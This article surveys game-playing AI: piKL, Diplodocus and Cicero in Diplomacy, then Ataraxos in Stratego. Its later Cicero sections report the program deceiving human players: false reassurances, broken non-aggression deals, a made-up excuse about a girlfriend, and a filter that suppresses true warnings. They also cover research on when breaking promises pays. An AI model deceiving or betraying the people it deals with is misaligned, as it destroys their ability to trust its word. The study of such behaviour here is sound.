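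The same failure occurs in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints under strict limits. Programs that score well with their training partners do badly with partners trained separately. Self-play can't reveal the problem, because a program's copies always share its conventions. In their paper on Cicero, Bakhtin and colleagues add that even unlimited computation would not guarantee good play with people.

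### Planning close to human play

A program could learn human conventions by copying people, but it would also copy their mistakes. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained the imitation model DipNet on more than 150,000 human games. One copy of DipNet later scored 0.8% against six SearchBots.

A copy can even be weaker than the people it learned from. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses chess models that learned from Lichess players of different strengths. The models of weak players seem to outperform those players, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found. But the model of players rated 1900 to 1999 appears weaker than they are, except in very fast games. One likely reason is that strong players plan ahead when they have time, while the model only predicts their next move.

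Jacob and colleagues added planning but penalised the program for straying from the imitation model. Their method, piKL, chooses the probabilities of the moves so as to maximise the expected value minus a penalty. The penalty is a number λ (lambda) multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best compromise follows this rule:

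new probability of a move ∝ human probability of the move × exp(value of the move / λ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The expression exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The value of a move is the final score the program expects after making it.

For example, people might choose one move with a frequency of 0.9 and another with a frequency of 0.1, where the first has a value of 0 and the second a value of 1. The first move keeps a weight of 0.9 whatever λ is, because exp(0) is 1. At λ = 10, the second move's weight is 0.1 × 1.105, and its probability after rescaling is about 0.11, close to human play. At λ = 0.5, its weight is 0.1 × 7.39 and its probability is about 0.45. At λ = 0.1, its weight is 0.1 × 22,026, and the program almost always chooses it.

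At λ = 0.5, the mixture scores higher than either extreme on the program's own measure. Copying people exactly has an expected value of 0.1 and no penalty. Always choosing the second move has an expected value of 1 but a penalty of 1.15, for a total of −0.15. The mixture has a total of about 0.25.

If both moves have the same value, the exponential factors cancel and the program chooses each move as often as people do, however small λ is. This is why the method helps with conventions. When two ways of arranging an attack are equally good, the program follows human habit, and it departs from that habit only when another move has a higher expected value. It can adopt moves that people hardly ever make. If people chose the second move only once in a million times, the program would choose it about 2% of the time at λ = 0.1 and more than 99% of the time at λ = 0.05. The program rules out a move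 completely only if the imitation model gives it zero probability.

In Diplomacy, the value of a move also depends on what the other players do that turn, so piKL works out everyone's strategy together. It calculates how well each move would have done on average against the other players' choices so far, applies the rule to every player, and repeats. Cicero later used piKL to predict what the people it negotiated with would do.

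Jacob and colleagues measured how often the method predicted people's orders in 226 no-press games and how well it scored against six copies of the imitation model. At λ = 0.1, it predicted people's orders as accurately as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it predicted them less accurately, but staying slightly closer to human play raised its score about 5% above that of planning with no penalty. DORA's choices matched only 29.1% of people's orders.

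### Diplodocus against people

These experiments used programs as stand-ins for people, and piKL had worked only as a search added to networks trained on human games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained by self-play that included piKL, and a tournament in which it played people. The researchers first trained an imitation model on about 46,000 games from webDiplomacy, using only the moves of the top half of rated players. Their program, Diplodocus, started from this model and improved by playing itself, with piKL in place of regret matching. The imitation model stayed fixed throughout training, so the program could not gradually drift away from human conventions.

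Diplodocus assumes players differ in how closely they follow human habit. When it plans, it repeatedly draws each player's λ at random from 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, but after the first turn it chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001. Scores run from 0 to 1, and in the rule above this λ turns an advantage of only 0.001 into a factor of about 22,000. Its own choice therefore depends almost entirely on expected score, and the human games matter mainly for predicting the other players.

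Starting from human games was not enough by itself. In matches among programs, two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%. A program that started from the same kind of imitation model but then trained by unrestricted self-play scored 15%, and DORA, retrained with the same network design, scored 13%. This comparison may favour Diplodocus, since five of the eight programs in the opponent pool used its planning method, so the tournament with people was a fairer test.

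The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and each of four programs played 50 games. The players knew that one opponent was a program but not which one. This mattered because several people in the no-press experiments had tried to identify the program so they could attack it, according to the supplement to the Cicero paper by Bakhtin and colleagues. The organisers paid people by the hour instead of by results to discourage collusion.

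| Program | Average score | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The ranking covers the 39 people and four programs that played at least five games. It uses Elo ratings, which correct for opponents' strength and for the advantage of some countries over others. The labels High and Low refer to the λ values used in training. BRBot learned the best reply to players who act exactly like the imitation model, including its blunders. Bakhtin and colleagues think Diplodocus has an advantage over BRBot because people make very damaging mistakes less often than the imitation model does.

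The standard errors on the programs' scores are 3 or 4 percentage points, so both versions of Diplodocus scored clearly above an even share. They were not clearly better than the best people, since the person ranked second averaged 25% over 13 games, with a standard error of 6 points. Bakhtin and colleagues claim only that Diplodocus played at least at the level of the experts in this group. A contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

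DORA, trained by pure self-play, scored 13% among people, which is close to an even share. That is a roughly average result, even though the same method had produced a program that beat top-ranked players one-on-one. Diplodocus-High scored 14 percentage points more than DORA, nearly three times the standard error of the difference.

Three expert players also reviewed games by all four programs without knowing which was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, though they disagreed about which version, and one called Diplodocus-Low very weak. They said DORA picked fights it couldn't win and annoyed its neighbours. In one game, playing France, it attacked its only ally, Italy. In another, playing Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. One expert thought it failed to allow for "vindictiveness",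 since people sometimes take revenge even when another move would score more. The copies of itself that DORA trained against never did this, so it probably failed to learn about revenge as well as conventions.

### How much human data a program needs

Diplodocus learned from the better half of an online site's players and then finished above almost everyone in a tournament that included experts, so the human data did not cap its play. Its imitation model predicted what other people were likely to do, and the program used self-play and search to find moves that would score well given those predictions. But it still needed the human games when its score depended on other people's cooperation.

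Later work on no-press Diplomacy still depends on models of human play. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to choose orders one unit at a time. They produced its training targets using piKL, with DipNet as the human model. DipLLM did not play against people, but in matches among programs it scored 23.0%, compared with 20.8% for Cicero and 5.7% for DORA. The researchers estimate that it needed only 1.5% as much game data as Cicero.

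A little human data may be enough for simpler conventions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars through the equivalent of about 63 years of self-play. The cars received a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Cars trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1% of test scenarios. Adding a penalty for straying from a model trained on 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 0.7%. A model trained mainly by imitating 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6%.

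The other road users in this test were recordings of real traffic, which could not react to the car. The simulations also took their roads, starting positions and destinations from real traffic data, so the program depended on people for more than the 30 minutes. The cars left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, up from 0.6%.

Programmers can sometimes write the conventions into the reward instead. Cornelisse and colleagues cite GIGAFLOW, a self-play driving program that needed nine separately tuned reward terms to drive naturally and cautiously. Another substitute is to train a program with self-play partners that have different conventions, which may help it adapt to a new one. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports that this training led to better coordination with people than earlier methods achieved in Overcooked, a video game in which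 players share a kitchen.

Bakhtin and colleagues accept that training with varied partners can work in Overcooked, but they argue that no set of training partners could be varied enough when there are as many possible conventions as in a language. Programs that invented their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English, so a program that negotiates with people has to learn the language from them.

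## Cicero: negotiating with people in Diplomacy

In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played full-press Diplomacy with people who did not know that one of the players was a program. To teach it to negotiate, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a language model on 40,408 human games from webDiplomacy, which included 12.9 million messages between players. To get past the limits of imitation, they added a planner, developed from the planning methods in Diplodocus, that decides what Cicero should do. The language model then writes messages that fit the plan.

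### One turn, step by step

In one test position, Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England that helps neither of them. It has just offered a truce that would let England deal with Russia and let France deal with Italy. Its next move depends on England's answer.

Cicero first predicts what every player will do. An imitation model uses the board, the recent orders and Cicero's own conversations to estimate how likely each set of orders is. It has no access to the messages the other players send each other. Cicero keeps up to 35 sets of orders per player, some from this model and others from a network trained by self-play, which proposes good moves that people rarely make.

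The imitation model is easy to fool. In another position, it predicted a 94% chance that England would land an army in Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to land in Belgium, although England had not agreed to that, and the model changed its prediction to an 85% chance of a landing in Belgium. Bakhtin and colleagues think this happened because people usually send such thanks only after a real agreement, so the model treats the thanks as evidence of one.

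Cicero corrects these predictions with piKL, the method that balances how people usually play against expected score. It runs piKL separately for each opponent, because each opponent has seen only their own conversation with Cicero. It predicts that a player will do what they said if people usually would after such a conversation and the player has little to gain from doing something else. No part of the program labels messages true or false.

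If England accepts the truce and offers to leave the English Channel in return for the French fleet going back to the North Atlantic, Cicero, playing France, predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw and moves its fleet back. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero puts the chance of an English attack at about 90% and attacks Edinburgh. If England tries to take advantage by asking France to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because it would be too vulnerable without them.

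Cicero chooses its orders by sampling 1,000 combinations of orders that the other six players might give and looking for the response with the highest expected score. It gives a small bonus to orders that a person would be likely to choose after the same conversations.

The result goes into an intent, a set of planned orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. Cicero's half is the move it currently plans to make. For the partner's half, the program picks the move that is best for Cicero from those that the partner might well make and that a person might well suggest at that point.

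The language model, which has 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), writes a message based on the intent, the board and the conversation. In one opening position, Bakhtin and colleagues gave it an intent in which England ships an army to Belgium with French help, and it asked France for support. When they changed the intent so that England would help France move into Belgium, it offered France support.

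Several filters then check the draft. In the league games, a group of 16 classifiers rejected 53% of drafts as likely nonsense. The researchers had trained these classifiers to tell real messages from ones with deliberate errors, such as the wrong country or number. Another filter removes drafts that would make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely, since those drafts probably contradict the plan. Simple rules also block insults, repetition and about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game", that tend to come with invented facts about life outside the game.

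One more filter is meant to stop Cicero from telling an opponent where it is about to attack. It predicts how the recipient would move after reading each draft and estimates how Cicero's planned orders would then affect its score. If eight drafts differ enough in value, the program throws out the worst three.

Cicero repeats the whole calculation each time it sends or receives a message, and submits its most recent plan at the end of the turn. It plans its messages only for the current turn. An intent also includes orders for the following turn, but these come from an imitation model without search. Cicero doesn't account for how a message might affect its relationship with a player later in the game.

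### What came from people and what from self-play

The human games supplied the language, but their messages weren't labeled with intents, so Bakhtin and colleagues had to add an intent to every message before they could train the language model to follow one. They couldn't just use the orders that players later gave, because people lie and change their minds.

Cicero's developers trained a model to predict players' orders from their conversations, leaving out the 5% of turns in which a player had most likely lied. They found these turns by estimating how likely someone was to begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". To label a message with both players' likely orders, they cut off the conversation at that point, added a line from each player confirming their orders, and ran the model on the result. In a test on 194 messages, its predictions included the orders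 mentioned in the message 97% of the time.

A false promise of support was therefore labeled "support". The language model learned to write messages that match the given intent when taken at face value, even though some of the players it learned from had been lying. During play, that intent is Cicero's actual plan, so its messages should usually be sincere when it writes them.

Two Diplomacy experts from the research team rated messages in 126 positions without knowing which model had written them. They found 93% of messages consistent with Cicero's plan when the model was given an intent, compared with 83% when it was given only the board and the conversation. They rated 37% of messages as high quality with an intent and 29% without one.

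Cicero's value function came from self-play because the human games provided only about 100,000 final results, and the result of a whole game is weak evidence about any one position in it. Simulating conversations during self-play would have taken an enormous amount of computation, so copies of the program played without messages. They started from a model that predicts the orders of all seven players together. Human allies often coordinate their orders in private, so this model's predictions reflected some effects of negotiation even though it used no messages. A version of piKL kept the copies' play close to those predictions as they improved.

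Self-play improved Cicero's score. Against six copies of a program that imitates people in both its moves and its messages, Cicero scored 32%, compared with about 26% when its value function was learned only from human games.

### The 2022 league

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, against 82 different people. It averaged 25.8% of the score, compared with an even share of 14.3% among seven players. Its six opponents in each game split the rest, so they averaged 12.4% each.

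Cicero ranked fourth by average score among the 46 players with more than one game, which put it in the top 10%. Of the three people ahead of it, one had played only two games and another only four. The third averaged 35% over 11 games, well above Cicero. So the league results don't show that Cicero was better than the league's best human players.

The format probably helped Cicero, because players had five minutes per turn to negotiate and a person had to divide that time among as many as six conversations. Cicero used a separate machine for each conversation, and each machine took 10 to 30 seconds to produce a message. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game.

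Short turns also made Cicero's mistakes less noticeable. In a practice game with one of the researchers, Cicero suggested that Italy move an army to Venice and later objected to the same move, and Italy pointed out that it had been Cicero's idea. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that such errors aroused little suspicion because people in a hurry make them too, and they expect longer negotiations to be harder for a program.

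The website tells its users that it takes part in AI research, but the researchers did not tell the opponents that these games included a program. They wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and they expected people to treat a known program differently. No player wrote during a game that they thought they were playing a program, although one voiced a suspicion in the chat afterwards. The researchers told all the players about Cicero when the study ended.

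### How much the talking helped

Cicero's high score could have come from better moves rather than good negotiating. Bakhtin and colleagues measured the effect of conversation by comparing its final orders with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before any conversation. They counted how often one player supported another's move and the other player made that move. Conversation raised Cicero's count from 2.1 such pairs of orders per game to 2.6, an increase of about a quarter, but the people in those games managed 3.5.

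Simulated games also suggest that communication had some value. A version of Cicero that neither sent messages nor considered them scored 10.5%, give or take about one percentage point, against six normal copies, which is less than an even share.

Message quality mattered less in another experiment. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could communicate and four could not. The three either used ordinary English, sent only messages about game actions, or sent random messages from old human games.

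Messages about game actions gave the best result, but only 0.2 supply centres more than random messages. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so the true effect could be zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. For comparison, an even split of the board gives each player just under five. These figures may understate the value of talking to people, since copies of the same program already have similar habits and less need to explain their plans.

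Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with people, whom they recruited from Diplomacy forums and paid at least $70 per game. Two to four people played in each game, with ten minutes for each turn, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Unlike the league players, these players knew in advance that they would face a program.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. Cicero also averaged more supply centres than people did when playing each of the seven countries, which is better evidence of its strength. The gap was largest for Austria, where Cicero averaged 7.9 centres and people 1.0, and smallest for Italy, at 4.1 and 3.9.

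Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero's strategy is probably superhuman, which goes further than their evidence. Some of the participants were top players, but 24 games against people of mixed ability can't show that Cicero would beat the best of them. One regular player in the 2022 league had also outscored it over 11 games.

Cicero was less successful than human players at changing people's minds. Before each negotiation, people entered the moves they were planning. The researchers counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient had not planned the move but then made it. Cicero's suggestions to people succeeded 10.9% of the time, while people's suggestions to one another succeeded 21.1% of the time. Cicero and the human players each made suggestions in about 8% of their messages, though Cicero sent nearly twice as many messages per player. An automatic system identified the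 suggestions, and about a fifth of the successes it reported were errors.

People may have ignored some good suggestions because they came from a program. Participants guessed which players were programs, and their average accuracy rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even people playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77. The experiment can't separate poor persuasion from distrust of programs, and there are no comparable measurements from the league, where people didn't know about Cicero.

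Together, the results suggest that Cicero won mainly by choosing good moves, and that talking helped it coordinate. They are weak evidence of how persuasive AI is today, because Cicero's language model is tiny by current standards.

### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Mike Lewis, one of its developers, said it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. Park, Goldstein and colleagues reject both descriptions in *AI Deception* (2023) because they found several cases in the published conversations in which Cicero had misled people.

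In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. It also agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. It finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

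In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. Cicero also told a lie unrelated to moves when another player asked where it had been after a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes. It said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Meta did not contest the findings when Agence France-Presse asked about them. The company called Cicero "purely a research project" and said it had no plans to use the research in its products (Taipei Times, 2024).

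### How a sincere promise leads to a betrayal

Cicero's design allows it to make a promise that matches its current plan and then break the promise when the plan changes. Suppose that Cicero, playing France, plans to stay out of the English Channel and tells England so. Two minutes later, Germany offers to support a French fleet into the Channel. Cicero recalculates, finds that an attack now has a higher expected score, and submits the attack while England is still relying on the earlier message.

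Earlier promises influence the new plan, because the imitation model takes the conversation as input and people often keep their word, but the influence is weak. Cicero rates a move by its expected score plus λ ln(p), where p is the probability that a person would make the move and λ is 0.003. Suppose people would keep a promise 90% of the time and make a particular treacherous move 1% of the time. The promised move then has an advantage of 0.003 × ln(90), or about 0.0135. Cicero will break the promise if the treacherous move adds more than about 1.35 percentage points to its expected share of the final score.

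Cicero doesn't have to tell England about the change. A warning would make the attack less likely to succeed, so the filter that protects Cicero's score would tend to remove it. The league version also saved time by restarting work on a message only when the recipient sent something new, so a message to England could be based on a plan made before Germany's latest offer. Promises about later turns are even less reliable, because an imitation model produces that part of the intent and Cicero makes a new plan when the turn arrives.

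A change of plan could explain the attack on Russia and the broken agreement to keep troops away. Park and colleagues argue that it can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had agreed to the attack before it reassured England. They are right that a single change of plan would not be enough, but the design allows false messages in other ways. Intents contain orders, and a promise to help if somebody else attacks is not an order, so the plan may have had little control over that message. The filter for contradictory messages also misses some. It caught 65% in a test that included only 20 of them.

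Another weakness, according to Bakhtin and colleagues, is that the language model had few examples of honest messages sent with hostile intent, because people rarely tell an opponent about a coming attack. When Cicero's intent was hostile, the model may have written the kind of friendly message that people send before a betrayal. The remark about a girlfriend probably came from imitation too, since players on the website often chat about their lives.

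Whether this counts as deception depends partly on the definition. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth. A program can meet this definition without having beliefs or intentions. Cicero's score filter fits it fairly well because it removes true statements that would help an opponent. Bakhtin and colleagues make a narrower claim, about whether Cicero's messages reflected its plans. Cicero could have been sincere in most of its messages and still left a player with a false belief when it mattered.

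### How often Cicero broke its word

Park and colleagues give examples but no overall rate. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured a rate across their 24 games with people. Their software converted messages into a formal description of the moves mentioned, then checked whether players made the moves they had committed to. The human players also marked every message they received that they thought was a lie.

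| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Messages the recipient thought were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% | 14.4% |
| Person to a person | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | not measured |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | not measured |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word about half as often per message as people did, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often. Its rate of broken commitments was lower partly because it sent more messages, about 205 per player in each game compared with about 107 for people. Per player, the software detected almost as many broken commitments per game for Cicero (1.3) as for people (1.4).

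The software also made many mistakes. When an expert checked about 4,800 messages, only about half of those the software had flagged contained a broken commitment (a precision of 0.51). The software also missed 29% of the messages that did contain one. Some false alarms came from short replies such as "Sure", from which the software sometimes inferred moves that nobody had promised. If people send more of these replies than Cicero does, the comparison would overstate how often people break commitments relative to Cicero.

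The software looked only for specific moves, so it would miss a false offer of alliance and probably would have missed the promise to defend England. The measured rates therefore don't refute Park and colleagues' examples, but they do suggest that Cicero broke specific promises no more often than people did.

People's suspicions were a poor guide to whether Cicero had lied. In a sample from four games, people marked 289 messages as suspected lies, and an expert agreed that only five of them were. People may have been suspicious because they knew a program was playing and because Cicero contradicted itself. They also lied more often to Cicero, marking about 5% of their messages to it as lies, compared with 2% of their messages to other people.

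### When breaking promises pays

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind tested how much a Diplomacy program gains by breaking its word. Their programs exchanged formal contracts instead of English. In one version, two players could agree not to attack each other that turn, and in the other, they could agree on the exact orders both would give. The programs found deals by simulating the next turn with and without each contract and choosing one that benefited both sides.

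When every program had to keep its contracts, those that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as those that could not. The researchers then let some programs break their contracts. The more sophisticated kind chose the orders that would do best if its partner kept the agreement. It won two to three times as often as the programs that always kept their contracts.

Punishment removed most of this advantage. Some programs refused to deal with a player that broke a contract for the rest of the game. Others went further and chose moves that lowered the offender's chance of winning, giving this as much weight as raising their own. When most players punished offenders this way, the programs that routinely broke contracts won less often than the programs they betrayed.

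Kramár and colleagues then trained a program to choose the best time to break its agreements against six opponents that punished betrayal. It waited until the immediate gain was large and the others had become too weak to retaliate effectively. It kept at least 99.7% of its contracts, and in the version with non-aggression agreements it typically broke its first one around turn 82 of a game lasting about 101 turns. It won only 1% to 2% more often than the programs that punished it. Human Diplomacy players also sometimes stay loyal until one decisive betrayal late in the game.

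So honesty can help even a program designed only to win, provided that others punish broken promises. But punishing an offender also sets the punisher back, so a program that learns from experience may stop doing it. In the league, players couldn't see one another's usernames during games, so it would have been hard for anyone to punish Cicero in one game for a betrayal in an earlier one.

Punishment also depends on knowing who broke a promise. Kramár and colleagues' programs could check every contract against the orders on the board, but the people in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games were usually wrong about which messages were lies. Software may help with this. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses the part of Cicero that estimates players' scores to flag proposals likely to be deceptive.

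## Ataraxos: beating the Stratego champion

Stratego has two players and no negotiation, so the theory behind self-play applies to it just as it applies to two-player poker. Programs were beating professionals at two-player poker by 2017, but none beat the best Stratego player until 2025, mainly because of the amount of hidden information in Stratego.

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the four nearest rows of a ten-by-ten board. Most are soldiers of different ranks, and the rest are Bombs and a Flag, which cannot move. Players take turns moving one piece. Moving onto an enemy piece starts a battle, which reveals both pieces and usually removes the one with the lower rank, or both if their ranks are equal. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or by leaving the opponent with no legal move.

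### Too many possibilities to list

A hold'em player can hold one of 1,326 pairs of cards, while a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways. The overall size of the game matters less than the number of these hidden possibilities. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) gives 10⁵³⁵ possible states for Stratego and 10¹⁶⁴ for Texas hold'em. Go has about 10³⁶⁰, according to *Stratego Master*, but programs beat the best people at Go before they did so at no-limit poker.

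The search methods that worked in poker, such as DeepStack's, rely on a list with a probability for every hand a player might hold. At the start of a Stratego game, the equivalent list would have more than 10³³ entries. A computer reading a billion entries per second would need over two million times the age of the universe to read it once. Gabriele Farina of MIT, one of the developers of Ataraxos, said that techniques developed for poker "definitely could not scale in this setting" (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

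### Self-play without going in circles

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature in September 2026) describes how Ataraxos gets around the problem. The program starts with self-play and uses no human games. One neural network arranges the 40 pieces, and another chooses the moves. Both learn from the results of the same games.

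Hidden information tends to make self-play cycle between strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, if a program plays rock too often, its copy learns to play paper, then the program learns to play scissors, and so on. Regret matching deals with this by averaging its strategies over time, but averaging is awkward with large neural networks, so Sokota and colleagues reduce the cycling instead.

The researchers penalise the move network for departing from a strategy that picks a piece at random and then moves it at random. Diplodocus had a similar penalty, but for departing from human play. Early in training, the penalty is strong and the learning rate, which sets how much the network changes at each step, is high. Over about 42,000 rounds, the penalty falls to roughly a 24th of its starting strength and the learning rate to a 20th. When the researchers reduced the penalty too slowly, the program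 stayed weak. When they reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly at first but then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

Training took 163 million games and 208 billion moves, or nearly 1,300 moves per game. The team wrote a simulator that plays millions of moves per second on graphics processors. They also trained the move network only on moves that turned out much better or worse than it had predicted, which were a quarter or less of the total. This made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast. The network also learned more from the same number of games, and the researchers cannot yet explain why.

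Self-play ran for a week on 16 high-end graphics processors. Training a third network, which guesses the opponent's pieces, took four days on four such processors. Together these runs would cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, not counting the researchers' time.

### Guessing the pieces and looking ahead

A hidden piece that has moved cannot be a Bomb or the Flag, and one that has crossed several squares in one move must be a Scout. Other clues are less certain. A piece that runs away from a Captain is probably weaker than a Captain, unless its owner is bluffing. Ataraxos therefore records which pieces have approached, fled from or declined to attack enemy pieces, and what ranks those enemy pieces had revealed.

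The guessing network, which Sokota and colleagues call a belief network, learned from games that the finished program played against itself. In each position, it received only what one player could see and had to predict the types of the opponent's hidden pieces. The simulator's record included the true types, so training could correct every guess. The network predicts the pieces one at a time, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones, which helps it avoid errors such as giving the opponent too many Marshals. It can therefore produce plausible complete arrangements without listing every possible one.

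Before each move, Ataraxos draws a sample of these arrangements and tries out every legal move in each of them. With 20 legal moves, it would use about 50 arrangements, for a total of 1,000 simulated continuations. Each continuation runs for 40 moves, with the move network playing both sides, and the network then estimates who will win. Ataraxos averages these estimates for each candidate move and adjusts its strategy by a rule much like piKL:

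new probability of a move ∝ exp(value / 0.022) × (network's probability)^0.91 × (random play's probability)^0.09

Suppose the network would choose one move 80% of the time and another 20%, and random play would choose both equally often. If the search estimates that the second move is worth 0.05 more, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1, that move's probability rises from 20% to about 73%. The program then picks a move at random according to the new probabilities, so it remains hard to predict. The whole calculation takes about 1.3 seconds on one graphics processor.

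The researchers measured how much each part contributed by playing games against a fixed program. They used an Elo scale, on which a 70-point lead means scoring about 60% of the points.

| Version of Ataraxos | Rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 |
| Search, with guesses that assume the opponent plays at random | 2,148 |
| Search, with learned guesses | 2,218 |
| Search with learned guesses, but no penalty for straying from the move network | 1,733 |

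Learned guesses seem to account for more than half of the gain from search, though the 95% confidence intervals for the two kinds of guesses overlap slightly. The comparison probably understates the value of inference, because the move network's input also includes how the opponent's pieces have behaved, which it can use even without search.

The last row shows a danger of planning against copies. In the simulated continuations, both sides keep playing like the move network. Without the penalty, the search chose moves that exploited that network's quirks but failed against a different opponent.

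Ataraxos's guesses about the opponent's pieces also depend on self-play. It estimates which pieces it would have if it had made the same moves, much as Pluribus interpreted its opponents' bets as if they were its own. A person may move the same pieces quite differently. To make the network less sensitive to this, the researchers randomly switched off parts of it during training, a standard technique called dropout.

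### The match with Niemeijer

Pim Niemeijer has won four world championships and 15 Dutch championships, and has spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. He played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks in 2025, with time between games to prepare. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The researchers told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so he knew he could keep using any weakness he found.

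Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four, a score of 85% with draws counted as half a win. If both players had been equally likely to win each decisive game, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of the 16 about once in 3,900 series. This calculation assumes the games were independent. They were not, because Niemeijer could change his approach as he learned, but that should have helped him. Top Stratego players also normally beat one another by small margins.

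This is more direct evidence about the very best human player than Pluribus's matches gave, and the margin is clear without a correction for luck. Anyone can watch the games in AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. A match against one opponent cannot rule out that some other style of play would give the program trouble, but it also played 40 games against people at the 2025 Stratego World Championship, winning 38 and losing two.

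The team built another version for Barrage Stratego, in which each side has only eight pieces. This version played 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. The guessing network wasn't ready at first, so the move network played without search.

| Opponent (world rank) | Search | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg (4) | No | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot (3) | No | 36 | 12 | 2 |
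| Pim Niemeijer (1) | No | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Search raised the program's score against Niemeijer from 55% to 67%, even though he had already had 50 games to study a similar opponent. With so few games, the difference could be due to chance. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) calls the guessing network the program's key advantage, but in Barrage the move network beat top players without it. Better self-play may have contributed at least as much.

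Experienced players noticed that Ataraxos puts valuable pieces near the front and often hides its Flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend. It tries some bluffs that people think are far too risky and uses others sparingly. When it is losing, it stalls and harasses its opponent in ways that some players find rude. Such unfamiliar habits could drive away a program's allies in Diplomacy, but Stratego has no alliances.

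### How DeepNash compares

DeepMind had announced success at Stratego three years earlier. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) said the game "has now been mastered" by their program DeepNash. Their research paper, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), claims only that DeepNash reached human expert level. DeepNash also learned by self-play, with a method designed to approach a Nash equilibrium, but it did not search or explicitly model its opponent. Its developers considered the search methods used in poker and Go too computationally demanding for a game as complex as Stratego.

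DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon in April 2022 and ranked third there. But Sokota and colleagues point out that most players had left the site by then, and only 25 appear in its final ranking for the year. The opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for repeatable weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Niemeijer.

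| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | about 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | less than $8,000 |
| Search during play | no | yes |
| World championship demonstration | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

Sokota and colleagues estimated DeepNash's cost, relying partly on one of its developers' memory of how long training took. The two programs have never played each other. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match and offered to build whatever it required, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works. The championship records come from different years and opponents, so they can't show exactly how much stronger one program is than the other. Niemeijer beat DeepNash and then lost heavily to Ataraxos, which strongly suggests that Ataraxos is better.

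### From Stratego to real decisions

Zewe writes that the system could be adapted to business negotiations and cybersecurity, and could someday help people plan military manoeuvres. Sokota and colleagues make a narrower claim in their paper, that practical AI is now within reach for many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

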